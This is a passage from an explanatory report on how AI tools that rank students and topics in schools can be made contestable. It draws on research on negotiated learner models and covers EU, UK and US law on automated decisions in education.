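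Researchers have considered different people as the ones who contest. In 2017, Hirsch and colleagues wrote about systems that support experts' decisions, and in the history class that expert would be the teacher. Mulligan, in *Shaping Our Tools*, argues that contestability does more than current laws and professional standards to keep health-care professionals actively engaged with the software they use. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) treats challenges from people who are subject to a decision as a separate design problem. The teacher may notice that a topic is too low on a list, but only the student knows that she is confused, so a school has to solve both problems.

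They also differ on what people should be able to contest. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, want public AI systems to be open to dispute throughout their life cycle, which would include the school's decision to buy the ranking tool. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) limits contestability to changing a past decision. This narrower meaning fits an appeal by one student, but if ten students appeal for the same reason, the school should fix the tool as well as their results.

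### Good reasons to change a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should, by decision-makers' own standards, lead them to reverse a decision. Suppose the school wants to see every student who needs help, and it invites anyone whose chance of needing it is above 50%. The tool estimates the nineteenth student's chance at 20%, so it leaves her out.

The tool may have broken the school's rule. If the software filed someone else's draft under her name, and her own draft would have put her chance of needing help at 60%, the decision is what Freiesleben and colleagues call "epistemically contestable". But 20% may be the right estimate for students with drafts like hers, and she may be one of the 20% who need help. If she is, the decision is "normatively contestable". This is a stronger reason to change it, because the school cares about whether she needs help, not about what her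 draft suggests. The teacher's list has no 50% line, but with time for only four conversations, the cutoff falls between fourth and fifth place.

*Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) points out that designers and policymakers often assume explanations make contestation possible. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanations are weak evidence, because they mostly show how the output would change if an input changed. For example, the teacher might learn that a longer draft lowers a student's priority. She could reasonably find that odd, since a student can write at length and understand little. But this would show only that the model is wrong about some students with similar drafts, not that it is wrong about this one. The table shows, for the history class, the evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues consider strong enough.

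| Evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Equally well-supported models disagree | One model puts the student in the top four and another, just as accurate, puts her nineteenth |
| An input is wrong | The software used another student's draft |
| The tool neglected evidence that would overturn the result | The student has been unable to follow the course for weeks |

A student shouldn't need evidence this strong to get a hearing. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* requires only evidence of a serious possibility of error to start a review. A student who says she is lost has surely met that standard, and the teacher can find out the rest by talking to her.

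A successful appeal against a ranking can also take a place from another student. If the nineteenth student gets one of Monday's four conversations, the student in fourth place loses his. Whoever hears her appeal therefore has to compare the two students, unless the school keeps a place free for appeals.

### Open learner models

Education researchers have worked on a form of contestable software since the 1990s. Many tutoring programs have a learner model, an estimate of what a student knows, and use it to choose exercises. An open learner model shows this estimate to the student, for instance as a bar for each skill. Some versions only let her inspect it, while others let her edit it or try to persuade the software to change it. In a fully negotiated model, the student and the software can each challenge an estimate, ask for reasons or accept a compromise.

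Bull and Vatrapu, in *Negotiated Learner Models for Today*, compare what happens when the two sides can't agree.

| System | How a student makes her case | If the disagreement continues |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Collins | She discusses the estimate with the software through menus | The model keeps both views |
| xOLM | She challenges a claim or the evidence for it | Her view prevails |
| EER-Tutor | She answers another question on the topic | The software decides |
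| EI-OSM | She adds evidence or a different explanation | Her teacher decides |

Mr Collins, a computer tutor that Susan Bull and Helen Pain described in 1995, taught students where to put object pronouns in European Portuguese. It stored each student's confidence in her answers next to its own estimate of her knowledge, and started a discussion when the two didn't match.

*Collaborative Student Modelling in Foreign Language Learning* (Bull, 1997) gives an example of what a program can't learn from answers alone. Twelve learners tried to write "The girls will see it at the cinema" in Portuguese, and ten got it wrong. One had forgotten that the pronoun goes inside the verb in the future tense. Another thought the sentence was in the present tense, and a third thought the word for "will see" meant "summer". These students needed different help, but a count of wrong answers would not have distinguished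 between them.

Bull also includes a sample negotiation about how a student studies rather than what he knows, with an experimenter playing the student. The student's record shows that he is good at applying rules, so the program suggests that he also try working out rules from examples. He asks for more information, reads a comparison of the two methods and declines. He picks "I need rules" from the program's menu of reasons, and the program suggests looking things up more or cooperating with others instead. He chooses to look things up.

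The reason he chose affects what the program suggests later. Because he said he needs rules, it won't suggest learning from examples again. If he had said he didn't feel confident enough yet, it would have repeated the suggestion later. A simple "no" button would not have recorded this difference. The history teacher's list has the same flaw if she can move a name but can't record why.

Evaluations of these systems were mostly small. Nine people tried Mr Collins, and they challenged estimates they disagreed with. The evaluation of Kerly and Bull's CALMsystem, in which children aged 10 and 11 discussed their science knowledge with a chatbot, offers better evidence because it had a comparison group. Some of the 25 children could only look at the program's estimates, while others could also negotiate them. Both groups got better at judging their own knowledge, and the group that negotiated improved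 more.

Students may be good at contesting an estimate of their knowledge that is too harsh but bad at contesting one that is too generous. In an experiment with an editable model, the software inserted false statements without warning the participants. Most of them fixed misconceptions that it had wrongly attributed to them, but nobody correctly fixed the false statements about what they knew. In another study, 110 children aged 10 to 12 used a model of their knowledge of cell biology, and they tended to raise their estimated level rather than lower it. The nineteenth student knows that she is lost, but a classmate who wrongly believes he understands the course would have no reason to appeal.

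According to Bull and Vatrapu, teachers who tried EI-OSM had mixed feelings about claims that students made without evidence, but thought such claims could start a useful conversation. In Bull and Vatrapu's own project, students can challenge an estimate and link to work that supports their claim. For example, a student might link to a spreadsheet of holiday costs to show that they can use mathematical information when communicating in English. The teacher then decides whether to change the estimate, and can explain that other work counts for more.

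### One challenge, step by step

Suppose the teacher wants to contest the topic ranking her school calculates with the Georgia Tech formula. In the earlier example, the treaties came third, behind alliances and reparations, because the survey had left them out. She can reteach one topic on Thursday. On Monday she reads several drafts that confuse two treaties and concludes that the treaties should come first.

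She could override the list by ignoring it and reteaching them. But other history teachers at the school may use the same ranking, and next week's list would have the same gap.

To contest the ranking, she first has to see the inputs, the weights, the score and any missing data. In particular, the display has to show that nobody asked about the treaties, because she can't tell that from the stored disagreement of 0.

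Next, she adds evidence. The formula has no place for the drafts she has read, and recording her concern in its teacher term wouldn't change the order, so on Tuesday she fills the gap in the survey by asking her class how hard they find the treaties. The students report little difficulty (0.15 on the formula's scale), although their questions suggest that 40% of them are struggling.

The software then recalculates the ranking with the same weights, so that everyone can see what the new evidence changed. The treaties now score 0.352 and alliances 0.347, which narrowly puts the treaties first. If disagreement had a weight below 0.175 instead of 0.20 and the other weights stayed the same, alliances would still be ahead. The recalculation shows that the old rank was unreliable, but it doesn't prove that the treaties deserve the lesson. The drafts are better evidence for that, so the teacher attaches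 three of them to her challenge.

Someone with the power to change the ranking has to answer the teacher's challenge. It might be the head of history, if he didn't choose the weights himself. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes that people should get an impartial reconsideration by a set deadline, with an explanation and a remedy. The teacher's lesson is on Thursday, so she needs an answer by Wednesday afternoon. The school also has to decide which ranking applies if she doesn't get one. If the old ranking stands, the easiest way to defeat a challenge is to ignore it, so her ranking should apply until someone replies.

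Finally, the school logs the old and new ranks, the evidence and who added it, the decision, the reason and the date. It also keeps the original record, because without it nobody could later check how often the ranking was wrong.

Park and colleagues' decision record supports the start of this process but not much of the rest.

| What the teacher needs | Does the Georgia Tech system provide it? |
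|---|---|
| The inputs, score and rank | Yes, for each topic |
| A warning that survey data are missing | Not in the published examples, and the formula treats missing data as agreement |
| A way to try other inputs or weights | Partly, since the code is public but she would have to run it herself |
| A way to add evidence | Partly, since the code accepts classroom observations but has no described procedure for objections |
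| A person who must answer by a deadline | None described |
| A log of the challenge and its outcome | None described, since the record covers only the recommendation |

Park and colleagues present their code as a demonstration and suggest human oversight procedures as future work, so these gaps aren't surprising. But if a school adopted the system as it is, teachers could inspect its ranking more easily than they could contest it.

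### Designing a ranking that people can challenge

Several design principles follow from this example, though the evidence for most of them is limited. Alfrink and colleagues note that little of the knowledge about contestable AI has been evaluated with practitioners.

A tool should mark missing data, because people won't know to fill it in otherwise. The support for this comes from a calculation, not an experiment. Filling one gap moved the treaties from third to first in the ranking. The drawback is that many marks create clutter. At Georgia Tech, 35 of the 54 topics would have been marked, and instructors might soon have stopped noticing.

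The display should also show how far a rank moves under other reasonable settings. Before Tuesday's survey, the treaties stayed third under the alternative weights that Park and colleagues tried, but moved to first under a different rule for missing data. A display that varied only the weights would have made the rank look more stable than it was. But a range of "first to third" is less useful than a single rank to a teacher who has only one lesson to plan.

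A person should have to act before a ranking affects a student. If tutoring invitations go out automatically unless the teacher stops them, the software's ranking will determine who is invited whenever she is busy. FeedbackWriter's empty comment boxes apply this principle, but the trial didn't test them separately, and the assistants saved no time. Having to act also doesn't guarantee careful thought. The Greek teachers all had to enter their own score, and many still stayed too close to the wrong score.

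Students and teachers should be able to add evidence, because they have information that the tool lacks. The studies of negotiated learner models suggest that even 10-year-olds can do this. But somebody has to check any added evidence. If the evidence is private, the log could include only a note that the teacher has further information.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a right to test a decision with changed inputs and use the results in an appeal, without the organisation having to reveal how its model works. It focuses on decisions in areas such as jobs, credit and housing, but the idea could also help in schools whose vendors keep their models secret. A student could find out whether a missing login record had lowered her ranking, but she couldn't test the effect of her difficulties in class, because the tool has no input for them.

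Schools should also check some students whom the tool didn't flag, since students who don't know they were passed over won't complain. Suppose the teacher sees the top two students on the list each Monday and draws two more at random from the remaining 26, without repeats. If the same two students stay at the top, she will see 24 of the 26 over a twelve-week term, so the student ranked nineteenth has a 92% chance of a conversation. If she instead saw the top three and drew only one at random, that chance would be 48% (12 out of 25). But students near the top of the list may have to wait longer when more places are random.

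Decisions should be reversible for as long as people might reasonably challenge them. The reversal of England's 2020 grades may have come too late for a student who had already lost a university place. A school could assign tutoring each week instead of each term, or keep a few sessions in reserve. But with weekly assignment students may lose continuity with their tutor, and reserved sessions may go unused.

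Students also need a way to appeal to a person, and they must first be told about the ranking. A sentence above the AI's comments could explain that the tool also suggests whom the teacher should see first, and that anyone can ask her privately for a conversation. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* suggests a practical test that includes whether the affected person can see how to challenge the decision. The history class now fails that test, and adding that sentence would fix much of the problem. A parent or another teacher, for instance, could help a student appeal.

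### Deciding who decides before building a tool

Schools can provide these rights more easily if they specify them before building or buying a tool. Kadir, Liow and colleagues (2026), in *From Misconceptions to Evidence*, studied ideas for four unbuilt AI apps from a workshop for science teachers. All four descriptions explained what students would do and what evidence the app would produce, but only two gave the teacher a specific decision. In one, a chemistry quiz, the teacher would choose which concepts to test. In the other, a physics app that used videos of students' investigations, the teacher would grade the work.

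None of the four descriptions mentioned a way for students to contest the app's conclusions. Two included a safeguard. The physics app had human review, and a dialogue guide about particles protected students' privacy but gave the teacher no right to approve or edit its guidance.

The descriptions were short, and the teachers may have taken such rights for granted, but a developer working from the descriptions wouldn't know that. Kadir and colleagues therefore recommend answering five questions first: what the learning problem is, what the student does, what evidence this produces, what the teacher decides and what safeguards apply. They haven't tested whether this leads to better tools. For a ranking, a school should add a sixth question about how students can challenge it.

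### Objections

More information about a ranking could make people trust it too much, and the experiment with random pass-or-fail predictions gives some support for this. The risk is mainly a reason to choose carefully what to show. A list of what the tool didn't know gives a student something to object to, whereas a paragraph justifying her rank encourages her to accept it. An experiment could compare the two by planting an error in a ranking and counting how many people shown each one challenge it.

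Appeals also take time. Three ten-minute appeals a week would use up Monday's half hour. For a ranking like this one, though, the appeal and the remedy are nearly the same, because a student who asks for a conversation can explain her problem in it. Formal appeals make more sense for decisions with larger consequences, such as who gets tutoring all term. Schools can also save time by reviewing similar complaints together. If several teachers complain about topics that the survey left out, adding those topics to the next survey would address them all.

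A harder problem is that confident families will probably appeal most, and each place they win may come from a student whose parents didn't appeal. There seems to be little direct evidence on who challenges school rankings, but in the English classes with an AI writing assistant, active students got more of their teacher's attention without any formal process. A school can reduce the unfairness by applying each successful appeal to everyone in the same position. If one family shows that the tool ignores drafts handed in on paper, the school should recalculate the rank of every student who handed one in. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* also recommends a public register of appeals and the rule changes that result. This could help families who wouldn't have known what to ask, although in a small school even an anonymous entry might identify a child. Random checks also help because nobody has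 to request them.

Finally, students could exploit rules they can see, like the student in Han and colleagues' stories who exaggerates how much he is struggling. EER-Tutor limits gaming by making students answer another question before it changes its estimate of what they know. That works well for a student who claims to know more than the model estimates, but one who wants help could get the answer wrong on purpose. A teacher who asks that student to explain the topic is more likely to notice.

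How much gaming the ranking matters depends on what students can gain. If they ask the AI assistant more questions about the treaties because they want another lesson on them, the ranking is working roughly as intended. Faking confusion to get one of four tutoring places does more harm, because another student loses out. Hiding the ranking's rules might not prevent this, since students can guess that looking confused attracts help. Hiding them would also make it harder for honest students to notice what the tool had left out.

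## What does the law require?

For now, the history teacher's school has few legal duties specific to its list. In the European Union, most of the rules written for AI in education don't apply until 2 December 2027, so data protection law matters most. In England and the United States, much of what governments have published for schools is guidance, which gives students no new rights.

### Which uses are high-risk in the EU?

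The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces Annex III, the list of these systems, as amended in July 2026. Point 3 covers four uses in education: deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes (including when those outcomes steer a student's learning), assessing what level of education someone should receive, and monitoring students for cheating during tests.

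A tool stays on this list even if a teacher makes the final decision. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's classification depends on what its provider intends it to do, and human involvement can't change that purpose.

However, the draft limits the second use to summative evaluation, which counts towards a grade or qualification. It does not treat formative evaluation, which helps a student improve, as high-risk, so it would generally exclude tutoring programs, adaptive exercises and dashboards that track students' progress for a teacher.

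That reading is open to challenge because the Act expressly mentions outcomes that steer learning, and adaptive software steers learning. The guidelines also aren't binding. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national regulators will probably follow the Commission. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the final guidelines are due by the end of 2026.

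### Preparatory tasks and profiling

A tool on the list can still be exempt from the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it doesn't materially influence a decision. For example, it may perform only a "preparatory task", such as indexing, searching or translating documents that a person will later assess. The vendor makes this judgement itself, but must document it and register the system.

The Commission interprets the exemption strictly. A tool may be preparatory if it gives a teacher general background, such as the relevant rules, but not if it recommends an outcome for a particular student. A related exemption for narrow procedural tasks covers software that averages grades a teacher has already given, but the Commission excludes tools that score or rank the evidence.

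Profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance, reliability or likely behaviour, removes the exemption. Predicting which applicants will struggle is profiling, but sorting applications by year group usually isn't. This seems to be because a profile is already a judgement about the person, so it can't be just preparation for one.

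A tool that profiles people can't be exempted from the high-risk rules if its use is listed in Annex III, but profiling doesn't make a tool high-risk by itself. A program could profile every student in a school and still fall outside those rules if Annex III doesn't list what the school uses the profiles for.

### Three tools under the Act

| Tool | Is its use on the list? | Could the exemption apply? | Likely result |
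|---|---|---|---|
| Grades essays | Yes, if the grades count towards a final result | No, because it proposes a grade for each student | High-risk |
| Ranks students for help | Probably not for informal help, but perhaps for a place on a programme | No, because it profiles students | Uncertain |
| Ranks topics for a class | Probably not | Perhaps not, because it may profile students along the way | Probably not high-risk |

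The essay grader is the clearest case, but its status can change even if the software stays the same. If it only comments on drafts, it is formative. The Commission gives the example of a learning assistant that writes a report with grades and advice at the end of each unit. The assistant supports learning, but it is high-risk because the teacher also uses its reports to decide students' grades.

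If a vendor sold an AI tool only for feedback and a history teacher glances at its draft scores before she settles the term's marks, the school may have given the tool a new purpose without meaning to. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes that an organisation that repurposes a system can become its provider under Article 25. The school would then have a manufacturer's duties, including risk management and technical documentation, which few schools could meet.

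The list of 28 names is harder to classify. It clearly profiles students, but as a guide to Monday's conversations it resembles the learning analytics that the Commission leaves out. Tutoring for a whole term is closer to the systems the Commission includes, which assign students to particular courses or programmes within a school, or recommend a placement and level of support for students with special educational needs. Twelve weeks with a tutor could be such a programme or just ordinary help, and the draft doesn't settle which. If it is a programme, the exemption isn't available.

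Ranking topics affects students less directly, since the output is a plan for the whole class. But Park and colleagues' formula first classifies each student as struggling with a topic or not, then counts those who are. That step looks like profiling even if the teacher sees only the total. Their system also scores individual students, and a school that switched on that feature would face the problem of the 28 names again.

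In its *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation* (2025), the AI Accountability Lab asked for more clarity on the Act's high-risk criteria and how they fit with data protection law. The lab focused on the education category because its team knew that field.

### What a school would owe its students

The main duties are in three articles, whose text the Commission publishes as *Article 14*, *Article 26* and *Article 86*.

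Article 14 mainly binds the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The article also explicitly requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, given how the Greek teachers handled harsh scores.

Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system, here the school. The school must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell students when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system.

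A school must ensure that input data is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, but only to the extent that it controls that data. This could require the school to include drafts handed in on paper, though it probably wouldn't require anyone to find out which students are ill. Articles 14 and 26 don't expressly require anyone to flag a score based on incomplete evidence.

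They also don't set a minimum time for each review or a share of outputs to check. A school could appoint a trained teacher and give her an override button but too little time to use it. She would have the formal power to change a grade, but students would gain little from it. A regulator might read "necessary support" to include time, but the text doesn't explicitly say so.

Article 86 lets a student ask the school for a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. A failed course might qualify, but a missed chat on Monday almost certainly wouldn't. The article gives her no right to a new decision. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations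 must at least be good enough to let people challenge the result.

### What the 2026 amendment postponed

These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new date is fixed, so it wouldn't change if the standards were delayed again.

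The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 14 and 26. Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX. Read literally, it has therefore applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk is in the postponed sections. A student who relied on Article 86 today would probably lose, though she would have an argument.

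According to Legal 500, the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline, which may apply to many state schools.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a school in the EU couldn't use the emotion-tracking cameras from Han and colleagues' stories to spot bored students. Schools must also take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use these tools. Before the 2026 amendment weakened this duty, schools had to ensure that those staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy.

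### When does a score count as a decision?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies now, whether or not a tool is high-risk. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. If an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must provide suitable safeguards.

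A December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice (C-634/21) made it harder for a school to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by putting a teacher at the end of the process. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

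The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation of a decision it hadn't made, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

Suppose the history teacher approves 28 final grades from the essay tool in ten minutes. That is about 21 seconds each, too little time to read an essay. After SCHUFA, a student could argue that the tool made the decision and the teacher only passed it on. The argument would be weaker for Monday's list, however closely the teacher followed it, because a missed conversation is unlikely to count as a significant effect. A term of tutoring again falls somewhere between the two.

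The comparison is limited because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas a vendor usually processes data on the school's behalf, so the gap in legal protection that worried the Court is smaller. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove much. The teachers on Tutoria left most comments unchanged, perhaps because many were right. A school would be in a better position if it could show that its teachers read the work, considered evidence the tool lacked and sometimes changed the result.

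European data protection authorities use a similar test in their guidelines on Article 22. Human involvement must be more than token and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Their examples of decisions with significant effects include those on access to education, such as university admission. The guidelines aren't binding, but regulators use them.

The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In February 2025, the Court ruled in a case about the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) that a complex formula doesn't meet this requirement. The company has to explain which personal data it used and how, in a form the person can understand.

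The older GDPR right is tied to solely automated decisions, but Article 86 of the AI Act covers any significant decision based on a high-risk system's output, even if a teacher really did make up her own mind. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that Article 86 may add little because the GDPR right overshadows it, but this may be too pessimistic for schools.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also covers decisions that a system "substantially informed". States that ratify it must ensure that people whose human rights are significantly affected get enough information to contest such decisions. The convention binds states rather than schools, so a student would depend on her country's own laws for this protection.

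### The United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and an organisation judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act allows more automation than the EU does, except where a decision uses sensitive data such as health records. People must be able to learn about a significant automated decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind British courts, but a teacher who approves everything without reading it would have trouble showing that their involvement was meaningful.

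England's one firm rule on grading comes from Ofqual, which has told exam boards that using AI as the sole marker of a student's work doesn't comply with the conditions they must follow. This protects students' exam grades but doesn't govern comments on a homework essay or the order in which a teacher sees her students.

For everyday work, the Department for Education relies mostly on guidance. Schools may use generative AI for tasks such as feedback, but the member of staff and the school remain professionally responsible for the result. The department also publishes product safety standards for generative AI, first issued as "expectations" in January 2025. They advise developers and schools on areas such as filtering, monitoring, security and testing. A product could do well in all of these areas without showing how it ranks students.

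### The United States

No federal statute deals specifically with AI grading. In July 2025, the Department of Education sent schools a letter on using federal funds for AI. It allows uses such as tutoring and personalised materials, and says AI should support teachers rather than replace them. The letter explains existing funding rules and gives students no new way to challenge a grade.

An older law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974, may be more useful to students and parents. It lets parents inspect education records and ask the school to correct anything inaccurate or misleading. These rights pass to students when they turn 18 or enter college. If the school refuses a correction, the parent or student can have a hearing before someone with no direct interest in the outcome. If they lose, they can add a statement to the record.

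A stored ranking that names a student is probably an education record. If the software had filed another student's draft under the nineteenth student's name, her parents could use the law's correction process to get the error fixed. The process would help less if the data were right but the judgement was wrong, because the law doesn't let families dispute the merits of a grade. It also depends on someone knowing that the ranking exists.

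State rules differ in what they cover and whom they bind.

| State | Binding rule | Effect on decisions about students |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | A 2025 law required public school districts to adopt an AI policy by 1 July 2026 | Each district has to have rules, but the law doesn't reserve grading for teachers |
| Illinois | A 2025 law stops community colleges from using AI as the only instructor of a course | A person must teach the course, but may use AI to help |
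| California | Privacy regulations approved in 2025 cover automated decisions from January 2027, including admission, credentials and expulsion | Students get rights against some private companies, but the rules don't bind public schools |

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on AI decisions that affect access to education, among other things. Its legislature then postponed the law's start date to 30 June 2026. A school there should check the current text before relying on it.

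California's regulations define most precisely what counts as a real review. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A teacher who can override the essay tool but reads only its suggested grade would fail the second condition.
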